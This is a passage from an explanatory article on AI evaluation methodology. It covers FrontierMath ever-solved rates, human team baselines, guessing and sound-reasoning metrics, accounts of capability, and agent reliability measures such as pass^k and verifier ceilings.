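Burnham's 70% ceiling does not depend on how many problems are faulty. He used an error rate only to estimate how much of the benchmark consisted of sound problems that current models could not solve. Epoch AI had originally estimated that 7% of the problems had errors, and in October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in 2%. To be cautious, Burnham assumed 10% and subtracted this from the 30% above his ceiling, which left 20%. His assumed error rate was far too low, since Epoch AI's 2026 revision dealt with errors in 42% of the problems.

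### Why it matters which problems a better model solves

Burnham wanted the 57% mainly as a baseline for judging later models. He would interpret a higher score as better reliability if the new model got it by solving problems that some earlier run had already solved, but would call it a meaningful advance in capability if the model solved many problems that no run had solved. The score alone doesn't show which of these happened.

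The institute had projected that a model would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. A model that solved every one of the existing 165 problems and no others would score 57%. To score 70%, it would have to solve 203 problems. At least 38 of those would have to be new, and more if it failed any of the 165.

The line between old and new problems depends partly on how many times people had already run models on them. Burnham gives the example of a problem that GPT-5 solves once in 1,024 attempts. He would say it was within reach in 2025, but it would probably still be listed as unsolved, so a later model that solved it regularly would seem to have gained a new ability. If the institute had run GPT-5 a few thousand more times, the same improvement would have counted as better reliability. The distinction is most informative when a new model solves many problems at once that had gone unsolved after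 many attempts.

### Eight teams of mathematicians

Human results on FrontierMath also depend on whether we count the problems solved by one team or by all the teams together. On March 30, 2025 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath competition*), about forty people met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to try a selection of the problems. Some had or were working towards doctorates in mathematics, and others were undergraduates with strong competition records. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes the rules and results. Eight teams of four or five had four and a half hours to work on 23 problems. They could use the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI or contact anyone outside their team. Seven problems were general enough for a good undergraduate. The other 16 were research-level questions in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory, chosen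 to suit the experts taking part.

The teams solved between 13% and 26% of the problems, averaging 19%. Eight problems, or 35%, were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's o4-mini attempted each problem once and solved five, or 22%, all of which at least one team also solved. It beat the average team by less than one problem and fell three short of the teams' combined total.

Neither human figure is fully comparable to the model's score. No team had an expert in all four advanced subjects, so the 19% is probably lower than a fully qualified team would achieve. The 35% is based on up to eight human attempts at each problem, while o4-mini had one. It is closer to an ever-solved share than to pass@8, because the eight teams had members with different expertise. Epoch AI settled on 20% to 30% as a reasonable range for human performance on the competition problems.

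Tier 3 problems made up 70% of the competition but only 40% of the full benchmark, which makes results on the two harder to compare. Epoch AI reweighted the competition scores to match the full benchmark's mix of tiers.

| | Average team | Solved by any team | o4-mini, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 23 competition problems | 19% | 35% | 22% |
| The same results, reweighted by tier | 30% | 52% | 37% |
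| The full benchmark, measured directly | – | – | 19% |

The reweighted scores in the last column are unreliable. They imply that o4-mini would score 37% on the full benchmark, but its measured score was 19%. The institute suspects that the competition's easier problems, the general ones, were less difficult than others in the same tiers. There were also only seven of them, yet they account for 60% of the score after reweighting.

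Whether o4-mini beat the average team in this event depends on which of its scores is used. With the reweighted scores, it wins by 37% to 30%, but with its measured score it loses by 19% to 30%. Both of its scores are below the combined human total. Epoch AI nevertheless suggested 30% to 50% as the most informative human baseline for the full benchmark, and expected AI to exceed it clearly by the end of 2025.

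The 52% for people and the 57% for models in the October study are hard to compare, though both count problems solved at least once. The models had 127 runs at all 290 problems, while the human figure comes from eight teams in one afternoon and relies on a doubtful adjustment. Over 20 runs, the share of the full benchmark that o4-mini had solved at least once rose from 19% to 33%, so extra attempts helped the model proportionally about as much as counting all eight teams helped the humans.

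The time limit probably held people back too. Teams had four and a half hours for 23 problems, which is less than 12 minutes each unless they divided the problems among their members. Survey respondents reported spending about 40 minutes on average on their favorite problem, while o4-mini took 5 to 20 minutes per problem. Epoch AI thinks human scores on FrontierMath could rise substantially with more time, citing research on machine-learning tasks in which people kept improving after AI systems had leveled off.

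## Does a correct answer show that the model can solve the problem?

An ever-solved share gives every correct answer the same weight, however the model arrived at it. But a single correct answer is good evidence of ability only if other explanations for it are unlikely. The model must have had almost no chance of guessing the answer, and it must not have seen the solution in training or found it online. The grading must be sound, since a model can get credit for repeating a mistake in the answer key. The model must also have used the skill that the evaluator wants to measure.

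### How often guessing succeeds

On a question with four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time, and the chance of at least one correct guess in ten is 1 − 0.75^10, or 94%. A pass@10 of 94% on such a test is therefore no evidence of knowledge.

Having more possible answers makes a lucky guess less likely, but many attempts can undo the benefit. In AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition that AI researchers often use as a benchmark, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A model that picks one of these at random is right 0.1% of the time, which hardly affects the score of a single run. But over 1,024 attempts at a problem, it has a 64% chance of being right at least once.

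| Chance that one guess is right | 10 guesses | 32 guesses | 100 guesses | 1,024 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (four options) | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% (FrontierMath's upper limit for problem writers) | 10% | 28% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% (whole numbers from 0 to 999) | 1% | 3% | 10% | 64% |
| One in a million | 0.001% | 0.003% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Real models don't guess uniformly. If a model works out that an AIME answer must be a multiple of 50, only 20 candidates remain, and 32 random guesses among them have an 81% chance of including the right one. But a model that makes the same wrong guess every time gains nothing from more attempts.

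The number of successes is much more informative than whether there was at least one. Suppose one model can solve an AIME problem on 5% of its attempts and another guesses at random. A correct answer on the first attempt is 50 times as likely from the first model. After 1,024 attempts, the first model is almost certain to have succeeded at least once, but the second has a 64% chance of having done so too. Their success counts would still differ clearly, at about 51 and one, but an ever-solved share discards those counts.

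FrontierMath mostly avoids this problem because most of its answers are large integers or complicated expressions. Burnham notes that his argument that one success puts a problem "within reach" works only on benchmarks where guessing scores about zero. His 1,000 extra attempts at ten unsolved problems provide a rough check, since none succeeded. If each attempt had a 1% chance of a lucky guess, the chance of all of them failing would be about one in 23,000. However, those ten problems may be harder to guess than most, since an easily guessed problem would probably have been counted as solved already.

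FrontierMath problems vary greatly in how easy they are to guess, according to a contributor to the benchmark who commented on the early 2025 essay *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. The commenter had treated resistance to guessing as a critical requirement, but another contributor, Daniel Litt, had written that he did not fully take in this requirement. Models could therefore have guessed the answers to a few of the problems they have solved only once.

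Complicated answers don't prevent memorization. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, cites research showing that GPT-4 had memorized most of a dataset for testing causal reasoning. On FrontierMath's Tier 4, the evidence is against a leak. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the 20 problems withheld from OpenAI, but only 25% of the 28 that OpenAI had. The difference was not statistically significant, but OpenAI's prior access can't explain the successes on the withheld problems.

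### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model can also get the right answer by making two errors that cancel out, or by spotting a pattern in small cases and assuming it always holds. A grader that checks only the final answer will count either as a success.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, propose a stricter measure called CoT-Pass@K. It counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning that the model writes before its answer, are correct. The formula is the same as Chen and colleagues' estimate of pass@k, except that c counts only these attempts. If a model gives 20 correct answers in 1,000 attempts, but only two of them have correct reasoning, its pass@100 is 88% and its CoT-Pass@100 is 19%.

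Wen and colleagues wanted to settle a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a model's final answers and training makes rewarded responses more likely. Earlier researchers had found that this training raises pass@1, but that the original model often catches up in pass@k when k is large. Some concluded that the training only makes the model quicker to find solutions it could already produce. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the original model's successes at large k were not real solutions.

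They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version of it trained in this way, DAPO-Qwen-32B, on five benchmarks, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. There was too much reasoning to check by hand, so they used a smaller language model as a judge. It checked each piece of reasoning several times, and they reported separate results for reasoning approved in at least one check, in a majority of checks, and in every check. They also reviewed some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand.

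The original model caught up with the trained one on ordinary pass@k and sometimes overtook it. But the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for every k on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which came out after the original model's training data ended, so neither model could have memorized its answers from that data. The models differed little on two easier benchmarks, MATH-500 and AMC23, because the original model soon found correct solutions with sound reasoning. Those problems may have been easy for it, or it may have memorized them in training. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

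The AIME result is consistent with guessing, since 1,024 random guesses per problem would be enough to solve most of the problems at least once. But it covers only one pair of models, and only mathematics. The judge also sometimes gave conflicting verdicts on the same reasoning. Mistaken approvals would probably have helped the original model, which produced more flawed solutions, so they are unlikely to explain the gap. Mistaken rejections are more of a concern. Wen and colleagues require reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, so a judge could reject a sound solution for skipping steps. Written reasoning is also an imperfect record of how a model reached its answer.

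The problem is likely to be worst where successes are rarest. Wen and colleagues write α for the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer and β for the chance that flawed reasoning does. If a model reasons soundly on a fraction p of its attempts, the share of its correct answers that rest on sound reasoning is

pα / (pα + (1 − p)β)

Suppose the model answers correctly 90% of the time when its reasoning is sound (α) and 1% of the time when it is not (β). If it reasons soundly in half its attempts, about 99% of its correct answers are genuine solutions. That share falls to 48% if it reasons soundly in one attempt in a hundred, and to 8% if it does so in one in a thousand. If the answer is very hard to reach by accident, so that β is one in a million, the share in the one-in-a-thousand case rises to over 99%.

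Frequent success doesn't guarantee sound reasoning either. Wen and colleagues repeated the training and labeled a practice question "easy" if the original model had answered it correctly at least once in 64 attempts. After 180 training steps, the model got most of the easy questions right nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning.

### Numerical answers and proofs

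Even when the model's reasoning is sound, a problem with a numerical answer may test a narrower skill than its subject suggests. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, written by a former silver medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, argues that such problems usually reward different skills from problems that ask for a proof. On AIME, someone who has practiced enough similar problems will almost always see the main idea, and the hard part is calculating correctly in the time allowed. The medalist had helped select competition problems and found it surprisingly hard to write creative ones with numerical answers.

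OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved 32% of FrontierMath when it could use Python, including 28% of the hardest tier. Yet the essayist could not find a recent Olympiad problem that the model could solve, and judged it worse at competition proofs than the essayist had been in ninth grade. One Hungarian competition problem asks whether a grasshopper can visit every positive whole number exactly once while making a jump of every positive whole-number length exactly once. Four ninth graders and one eighth grader solved it. The model never did, and it consistently got even the yes-or-no answer wrong. Since a coin toss would get that answer right half the time, a grader has to check the proof to tell whether a model has solved the problem.

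The comparison was not entirely fair. OpenAI's tests gave the model much more time to reason than the public version had, and Epoch AI measured only 11% with its own scaffold. Epoch AI also found that o3-mini did much better on the easiest tier than on the other two, which makes it less likely that the hard problems were actually easy. Later models are far better at proofs than o3-mini was, but a correct number still doesn't show that a model could prove its answer. Like a mathematician, the model may have reached the number by trusting a plausible conjecture.

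### The 2011 preprint

GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before. According to Epoch AI's preliminary analysis, it appeared to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work the problem's author had intended. The author had not known about the preprint.

If the problem was meant to test whether a model could develop the argument itself, this success is weak evidence that it can. The model may have had to work out only the last few steps, and it might fail on an equally difficult problem for which no such paper exists.

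Finding relevant literature is a research skill. Mathematicians are supposed to look for existing results before proving everything from scratch, and here the model found a paper that an expert on the problem had missed. It also had to recognize that the paper was relevant and apply its result correctly. A reader commenting on Epoch AI's post called this "closer to research" than to brute force. FrontierMath allows web search, so using the paper was not cheating.

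The success is therefore good evidence that GPT-5.4 Pro with its tools could solve this problem, but weaker evidence that the model could have produced the missing mathematics itself. An evaluator could test the second claim by running the model without search, or by changing the problem so that the preprint no longer covers it.

### Luck and ability

Philosophers have studied similar cases in people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) recounts Anthony Kenny's example of a hopeless darts player who hits the bull's-eye once in a lifetime. The throw proves that a hit was possible, but Kenny concludes that the player lacks the ability to hit the bull's-eye because the player can't repeat it. A single failure can also mislead, since a good golfer who misses an easy putt still has the ability to make it.

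In Kenny's other example, anyone can pick a card that is either red or black from a pack, but nobody can reliably pick a red one without seeing the faces. *Agents' Abilities* (Jaster, 2020) applies the same reasoning to a dartboard. A player who can hit the board always hits some square millimeter of it, but that doesn't mean they can hit any particular one. Similarly, a model can always guess a whole number below 1,000 on an AIME problem, and one of those numbers is correct, but it doesn't follow that the model can find the correct one.

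Alfred Mele distinguishes simple ability from intentional ability. People have the simple ability to do whatever they actually do, so someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll a six. Intentional ability also requires some control over the result, though philosophers disagree about how much. A model that solves a problem is able to solve it in the simple sense, but a user deciding whether to rely on the model needs to know about intentional ability.

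Jaster holds that a person has an ability if they succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to. Their track record covers only the attempts they actually made, and is evidence of that proportion. What counts as high enough depends on the context, and one success is rarely enough. She also allows that the quality of a performance matters, and that in some contexts a person's best performance counts most.

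Harding and Sharadin adapt these ideas to AI without assuming that models have intentions. They call a model capable of a task if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at that task. The conditions include the prompt and the method of choosing tokens. The reliability requirement excludes a model that picks every token at random. Such a model would have some chance of producing any correct answer, but crediting it with mathematical ability would be odd.

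The part about explanation excludes answers that are reliably correct by coincidence. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, then asks for 23 + 34, the model will answer correctly without showing that it can add. Harding and Sharadin suggest testing for this by changing the input. If the model is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, while replacing "+" with "plus" should not. Researchers used a similar method on BERT, an early language model that did well on tests of whether one statement follows from another. BERT often relied on shortcuts, such as accepting a conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and its performance fell on examples where the shortcuts failed.

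Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the test has limits. For some tasks, any change to the input changes the task, and it can be hard to know how much rewording is enough to rule out memorization. Two different processes may also produce the same outputs on every test, in which case researchers would have to examine the model's internal workings.

### One success in a hundred attempts

Suppose a system solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, and the answer is almost impossible to guess. On Kenny's view, the success alone doesn't establish an ability, because the system may be unable to repeat it. In Mele's simple sense, the system was able to solve the problem, but this doesn't show whether it had control over the result.

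On Jaster's account, the 1% is a track record. It gives a rather imprecise estimate of the underlying success rate. If the attempts are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%. Even 5.4% is too low for most purposes, but the threshold can be lower when one success matters a great deal. Harding and Sharadin make a similar exception for harmful capabilities such as producing hate speech, where a single success may be cause for concern.

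*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats a problem as effectively impossible for a model if the success rate is below a tiny value ε, and as within the model's stable capability only if the rate reaches a higher value δ. A problem with a 1% success rate would usually fall in between, at what the paper calls the frontier of learning. δ is meant to exclude "lucky guesses", but a threshold can't do that by itself. Random guessing succeeds 25% of the time on a four-option question, while a model may solve a problem like Burnham's ten-step example only once in a thousand attempts, even if its reasoning in that attempt is sound.

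On Harding and Sharadin's account, the reasons for the 99 failures matter. If the model refused to answer or addressed a different question in 90 of them, those attempts don't count, and its success rate is one in ten. A different prompt might also make it reliable, so the failures don't prove that it lacks the capability. But Harding and Sharadin define a capability over a range of similar problems, and repeated attempts at one problem reveal little about the others. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) similarly defines capability as a consistent pattern across groups of similar test items.

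What counts as the system also matters. Harding and Sharadin suggest treating any part of the scaffold that stays fixed across evaluations as part of the model. If the scaffold makes a hundred attempts and a perfect checker picks out any correct one, a model with a true success rate of 1% per attempt becomes a system that succeeds 63% of the time. One could reasonably say that this system has an ability the model lacks on a single attempt. But with the same checker and no limit on attempts, the model that picks tokens at random would eventually succeed too, so the claim means little unless it includes the number of attempts.

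## How much less reliable is a model than its at-least-once rate suggests?

A scaffold that makes a hundred attempts and keeps the correct one needs a way to recognize it. A benchmark provides an answer key for this. Outside a benchmark, users often make one attempt, can't easily tell whether it worked, and come back the next day with a similar request. They need a model that succeeds every time, and few models do so on all the problems they have solved once.

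Suppose a model solves a problem on 70% of its attempts. In three independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.3^3, or 97%, while the chance of three successes is 0.7^3, or 34%. With ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is over 99.9%, while the chance of ten successes is about 3%.

### Success on every attempt

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, to measure the reliability of customer-service agents. The benchmark has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. A language model plays the customer, who might want to return a water bottle and exchange a lamp. The agent has to get the details from the customer, follow a written policy, and use tools that read and change the company's database. After the conversation, a program compares the database with the only correct outcome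 and checks that the agent gave the customer the required information.

Yao and colleagues consider pass@k suitable for tasks like programming, where tests can pick out a working solution. A customer-service agent, by contrast, has only one chance with each customer.

To estimate pass^k for a task from c successes in n attempts, they use

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain only successes. With 7 successes in 10 attempts, 35 of the 120 ways to choose three attempts contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^3 is 29%. Cubing the observed rate of 70% gives 34%, but this estimate is biased, like the plug-in estimate of pass@k. If the true rate is 70%, cubing the rate observed in ten attempts gives 38.6% on average, while the true pass^3 is 34.3%. Using the observed rate this way overestimates pass^k and underestimates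 pass@k on average, so the gap between them looks smaller than it is.

GPT-4o, the best model that Yao and colleagues tested, completed 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt but fewer than 25% on all eight attempts (pass^8). If every task had been equally hard for it, eight successes in a row would have happened only about 2% of the time. The real figure was much higher because the model completed some tasks almost every time. A single-attempt score of 61% is compatible with any pass^8 from 2% to 61%, just as it is compatible with a range of pass@k values.

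The agent ran at temperature zero and the simulated customer at temperature one, so much of the inconsistency probably began with small differences in what the customer wrote. That makes the result more relevant to real use, where customers word the same request differently.

### Twenty attempts at 507 business tasks

*One Success Isn't Reliability* reports a larger test of the same kind, called Thinkingbox. It has 507 tasks from five invented companies: a shop, a hotel-booking service, a car insurer, a bank's internal IT desk and a consulting firm's IT and HR desk. The researchers gave 18 models 20 attempts at each task, or 10,140 attempts per model. Every attempt started from a fresh copy of the company's databases. A program then compared the databases with the expected result and failed the attempt if any change was missing, wrong or unnecessary. On 30 tasks, a language model also checked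 the agent's final message, for example to make sure it did not reveal confidential information about a hotel.

The table shows seven of the models, in order of their single-attempt scores.

| Model | One attempt (pass@1) | At least once in 20 | All 20 times | Tasks never solved | Tasks solved sometimes | Tasks always solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 106 | 160 | 241 |
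| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% | 45 | 334 | 128 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 16.2% | 67 | 358 | 82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 88.6% | 20.1% | 58 | 347 | 102 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% | 147 | 129 | 231 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% | 31 | 408 | 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 7.5% | 54 | 415 | 38 |

The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved in all 20 attempts, which is the unbiased estimate of pass^20. The published pass^20 scores are higher for most models, including 17.6% for Kimi K3, because the researchers used the shortcut of raising each task's observed success rate to the 20th power. They chose it deliberately, since the unbiased estimate gives no credit for a task unless all 20 attempts succeed. With the shortcut, a task solved 19 times out of 20 counts as about 36% of a success. For Claude Opus 5, however, both methods give 47.5%.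 That is odd, since even one task with 19 successes would have raised the published score, so the published scores may not be comparable between models.

Models with similar single-attempt scores can differ in how consistently they solve the same tasks. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 differ by only one percentage point on a single attempt, but Astra always solved 231 tasks and never solved 147, while Kimi K3 always solved 68 and never solved 31. A second attempt by Astra usually has the same result as the first, whereas Kimi K3 solved four tasks in five on some attempts and failed them on others.

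The ranking of the 18 models therefore depends heavily on the measure. Kimi K3 comes first for tasks solved at least once in 20 attempts, sixth on a single attempt and seventh for tasks solved on all 20. Astra comes eleventh, fifth and second on the same measures. Claude Opus 5 comes ninth for tasks solved at least once and first on the other two measures.

The gap also depends on the kind of task. The same researchers gave GPT-5.4 five attempts at each of the 164 short programming problems in HumanEval+. It solved 97% at least once and 88% every time. Those problems require no conversation and no coordination between several databases, and most are easy for current models.

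Some of the failures on Thinkingbox had causes outside the model. Technical errors counted as failures, and the simulated customer sometimes made things up. When two language models audited 19,390 of the customer's replies, they flagged 6.3% for unsupported or contradictory claims, although human reviewers upheld only about half of the flags they examined. These faults matter more when a task must succeed on every attempt. If 1% of attempts fail for outside reasons, an agent that never makes a mistake will still complete only about 82% of tasks on all 20 attempts.

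Outside faults are unlikely to explain most of Kimi K3's inconsistency, though, because Claude Opus 5 completed 241 of the same tasks without a single failure. The test is also lenient on 477 tasks, where the program doesn't check what the agent told the customer, so an agent that made the right change but described it wrongly would still pass.

### Between once and always

Researchers have proposed measures with an adjustable threshold, usually written τ, in addition to the very low bar of one success in 20 attempts and the very high bar of 20 in 20.

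G-Pass@k is the chance that at least a fraction τ of k attempts succeed. For the problem that a model solves 70% of the time, the chance of at least two successes in three attempts is 78%, compared with 97% for at least one and 34% for all three. G-Pass@k equals pass@k when τ is low enough to require only one success, and pass^k when τ is 100%.

Cover@τ is the share of problems that a model solves on at least a fraction τ of its attempts. Models A and B in the first section's table have the same pass@4 after four attempts at each of five problems. With a threshold of one half, model A scores 40%, because it solved two of the five problems at least twice, and model B scores 20%. Plotting Cover@τ for every threshold shows how much of a model's score comes from problems it nearly always solves. The average height of that curve is pass@1, because a problem with a 75% success rate counts at 75%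 of the thresholds.

The choice of threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and a small number of attempts can put a problem on the wrong side of it. If the threshold is one half, a model that solves a problem 45% of the time still has a 61% chance of meeting it in four attempts, by succeeding at least twice. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* recommends publishing pass@1, pass@k and pass^k together, with margins of error, because they measure different things.

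Repeating the same task tests only part of what people mean by reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, whose 2026 work the *Framework* summarizes, divide the reliability of agents into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They found that more capable agents were not necessarily proportionately more reliable. Pass^k measures only consistency, so an agent could have a perfect pass^k and still fail when a customer words a request unusually, or give no warning of which requests it is likely to get wrong.

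Pass^k also counts all failures equally, although doing nothing is usually less harmful than refunding the wrong customer. In an analysis of failed Thinkingbox attempts by 12 models, 43% of the attempts left at least one unintended extra change in the database.

### Finding the good attempt without an answer key

If three attempts have a 97% chance of including a correct answer, a user must still identify that answer to benefit fully. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, splits the chance that a system submits a correct answer into two factors: the chance that at least one candidate is correct, and the chance that the system then selects a correct one. Making more attempts raises the first factor but can leave the second low.

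An agent's own behavior is a poor guide to which attempts worked. In the analysis of 12 models, most of the 79,853 failed Thinkingbox attempts would have looked like finished work to the customer. 81% ended with a normal closing message after the agent had made at least one change to the database, and in 67%, the last tool response also contained no explicit error.

The simplest way to choose among a model's attempts is majority voting, where the system submits the most common answer. This needs no checker and works well when the model is usually right. If each attempt is right 70% of the time, the most common of three answers is right at least 78% of the time, and more votes raise that further. But if the model is right on only 5% of its attempts and gives one particular wrong answer on 20%, more votes make that wrong answer more likely to win. Voting therefore tends to fail on problems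 that the model rarely solves. Iyengar found this gap in the records that Brown and colleagues collected for a small Llama model on MATH. With enough attempts, the model produced a correct answer to 98% of the problems, but majority voting leveled off near 43%. Voting also requires answers that can be matched automatically, which rules out most essays and computer programs.

Another option is to have a language model judge each candidate. Iyengar analyzed the verdicts of eight such judges on answers by a larger Llama model to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A judge picked at random accepted 93% of the correct answers, but also 51% of the wrong ones. Taking the majority of nine verdicts raised these figures to 95% and 53%, and barely changed the share of problems for which the system submitted a correct answer. The judges tended to make the same mistakes, and a third of the wrong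 answers were accepted by at least six of the eight.

On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the extra verdicts did raise the share of correct submissions, by 1.2 percentage points with four candidates per question and by 4.8 points with 64.

Submitting the candidate with the highest score can work better than asking judges to accept or reject candidates. On MATH-500, choosing by a combined score from many judges and reward models (models trained to rate answers) gave a correct submission on 86% to 93% of problems, compared with about 81% for the judges' verdicts. On GPQA, however, the same method was correct on only about 43%, compared with 46% to 49% for a single verdict. No method was best on both benchmarks, so a user would need to test them on questions with known answers to find out which to trust.

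Strict judges cause a different problem when there are few candidates. Iyengar studied a judge for software repairs on SWE-bench Verified and rejected every repair it rated below 50%. With only one attempt per problem, this lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct repairs and there was no other candidate to submit.

### How a checker's mistakes limit the gain from more attempts

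A common way to use a checker is to keep trying until an answer passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that false positives (wrong answers that pass the check) limit how well this method can work, no matter how many attempts are made.

Suppose a model writes a correct program on 5% of its attempts, and the tests accept every correct program and 10% of the wrong ones. In 1,000 attempts, the model will write about 50 correct programs, which all pass, and 950 wrong ones, of which about 95 pass. Only about 50 of the 145 accepted programs, or 34%, are therefore correct. Another 1,000 attempts would produce more accepted programs, but still only about 34% of them would be correct.

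Iyengar gives the general formula. Let p be the model's success rate on the problem, t the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The chance that one attempt is both correct and accepted is a = tp, and the chance that it is accepted at all is s = a + f(1 − p). If the system makes N attempts and submits one of the accepted answers at random, its chance of being right is

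(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor is the chance that an accepted answer is correct, which does not depend on N. The second is the chance that the checker accepts at least one answer, which approaches one as N grows. In the example, the system is right 27% of the time with ten attempts and 34% with a hundred, although the chance that a hundred attempts include a correct program is over 99%.

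The table gives the ceiling for different success rates, assuming that the checker accepts every correct answer.

| Model's success rate per attempt | Checker accepts 10% of wrong answers | Checker accepts 1% | Checker accepts 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 34% | 84% | 98% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |

A fairly inaccurate checker is good enough for a problem that the model solves half the time. But if the model solves a problem only once in a hundred attempts, about half of the answers that pass the check will be wrong, even if the checker accepts only one wrong answer in a hundred.

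Stroebl and colleagues tested the argument on two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the checker and a much larger set of tests to decide which programs really worked. One program was supposed to return only the positive numbers from a list, but it converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained no decimals. Among the programs that passed the original tests, those by weaker models were wrong more often than those by stronger models. For some weaker models, even an unlimited number of attempts could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o.

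Iyengar's figures seem to point the other way, but both results can be true because Iyengar's are percentages of wrong programs, not of accepted ones. HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. A strong model's mistakes are subtler and so more likely to pass, but it makes far fewer of them. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 2% of its wrong programs pass, about 15% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, only about 3% of its accepted programs are wrong.

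When wrong answers do damage, it can be best to limit a model to a few attempts. Stroebl and colleagues gave one point for each correct program submitted and took away up to eight for each wrong one. If a wrong program loses four points, submitting is worthwhile only when the program has more than an 80% chance of being correct. With that penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models in the comparison, even though no points were deducted for making attempts. A model solves easy problems in its first few attempts, so a program that passes only after many tries is usually for a hard problem and more likely to be wrong. With smaller penalties, the best limit varied widely between models and was much higher for the Code Llama models.

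The ceiling matters less where good checks exist. Stroebl and colleagues found that most of the effect came from problems with poor tests, though they studied only programming and used models that are now old. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs on CodeContests and found that wrong programs rarely passed the tests published with each problem. The main obstacle was that the models never produced a correct program for most problems.

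In formal mathematics, a proof checker eliminates false positives, provided that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. If the checker rejects a correct proof or runs out of time, the system can try again. A researcher can therefore run thousands of attempts at an open problem, such as one posed by Paul Erdős, without reading the failures.

Customer service has no equivalent. Thinkingbox grades each attempt against a correct final database state written in advance, which a real company would not have for a new request. Retrying can also do harm, because the first attempt may already have refunded the wrong order. For these tasks, the at-least-once rate measures an ability that the company cannot use.

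### The cost of a usable success

If each attempt costs c, checking it costs v, and the model succeeds at rate p, a user who checks every attempt until one works will spend (c + v)/p on average. Suppose an attempt costs $0.30. With a free and exact checker, a problem that the model solves 5% of the time costs $6. If a person has to spend $5 worth of time checking each attempt, the same problem costs $106, of which $100 is for checking. At a success rate of 70%, the cost with a human checker falls to $7.57.

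Thinkingbox estimated costs from each model's token use and the lowest listed prices in September 2026. It divided the cost of all of a model's attempts, including failures, by the number of successful attempts and, separately, by the number of tasks the model solved 20 times out of 20.

| Model | Cost per successful attempt | Total cost per task solved all 20 times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $0.127 | $9.76 |
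| GPT-5.4 | $0.131 | $6.80 |
| Kimi K3 | $0.242 | $20.68 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $0.291 | $7.45 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $0.475 | $13.30 |

Astra costs more than Kimi K3 per successful attempt, but about a third as much per task that it always solved. The last column divides the cost of all 10,140 attempts by the small number of tasks that were always solved, so it is useful for comparing models but does not show the cost of getting one task done reliably.

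Neither column includes the cost of checking or the damage from failures, and including them can change which model is cheapest. GPT-5.6 Sol is slightly cheaper than GPT-5.4 per successful attempt, but it produces about 62 failures for every 100 successes, compared with 53 for GPT-5.4. If each failure costs the company more than about five cents to fix, GPT-5.4 is cheaper.

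## Why do some problems stay unsolved?

An evaluator can calculate the cost of a success only for problems that a model solves at least sometimes. As of October 2025, 125 of the 290 private problems in FrontierMath's main set had not been solved in any recorded attempt. A problem can stay unsolved for four reasons. The models may lack an idea or skill that the solution requires. They may be able to solve it, but so rarely that no recorded attempt has succeeded. They may have run out of tokens or needed a tool they didn't have. Or the problem may be faulty, so that the grader rejects the correct answer.

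A better model can supply a missing skill, more attempts can produce a rare success, and a larger budget or a search tool can remove an external limit. None of these reliably helps when the problem itself is faulty, because someone has to correct it. But all four cases look the same on a benchmark's score sheet, which shows only failed attempts.

### What repeated failure can show

If a model solves a problem with probability p, it fails n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that probability drops to 5%, which is

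1 − 0.05^(1/n)

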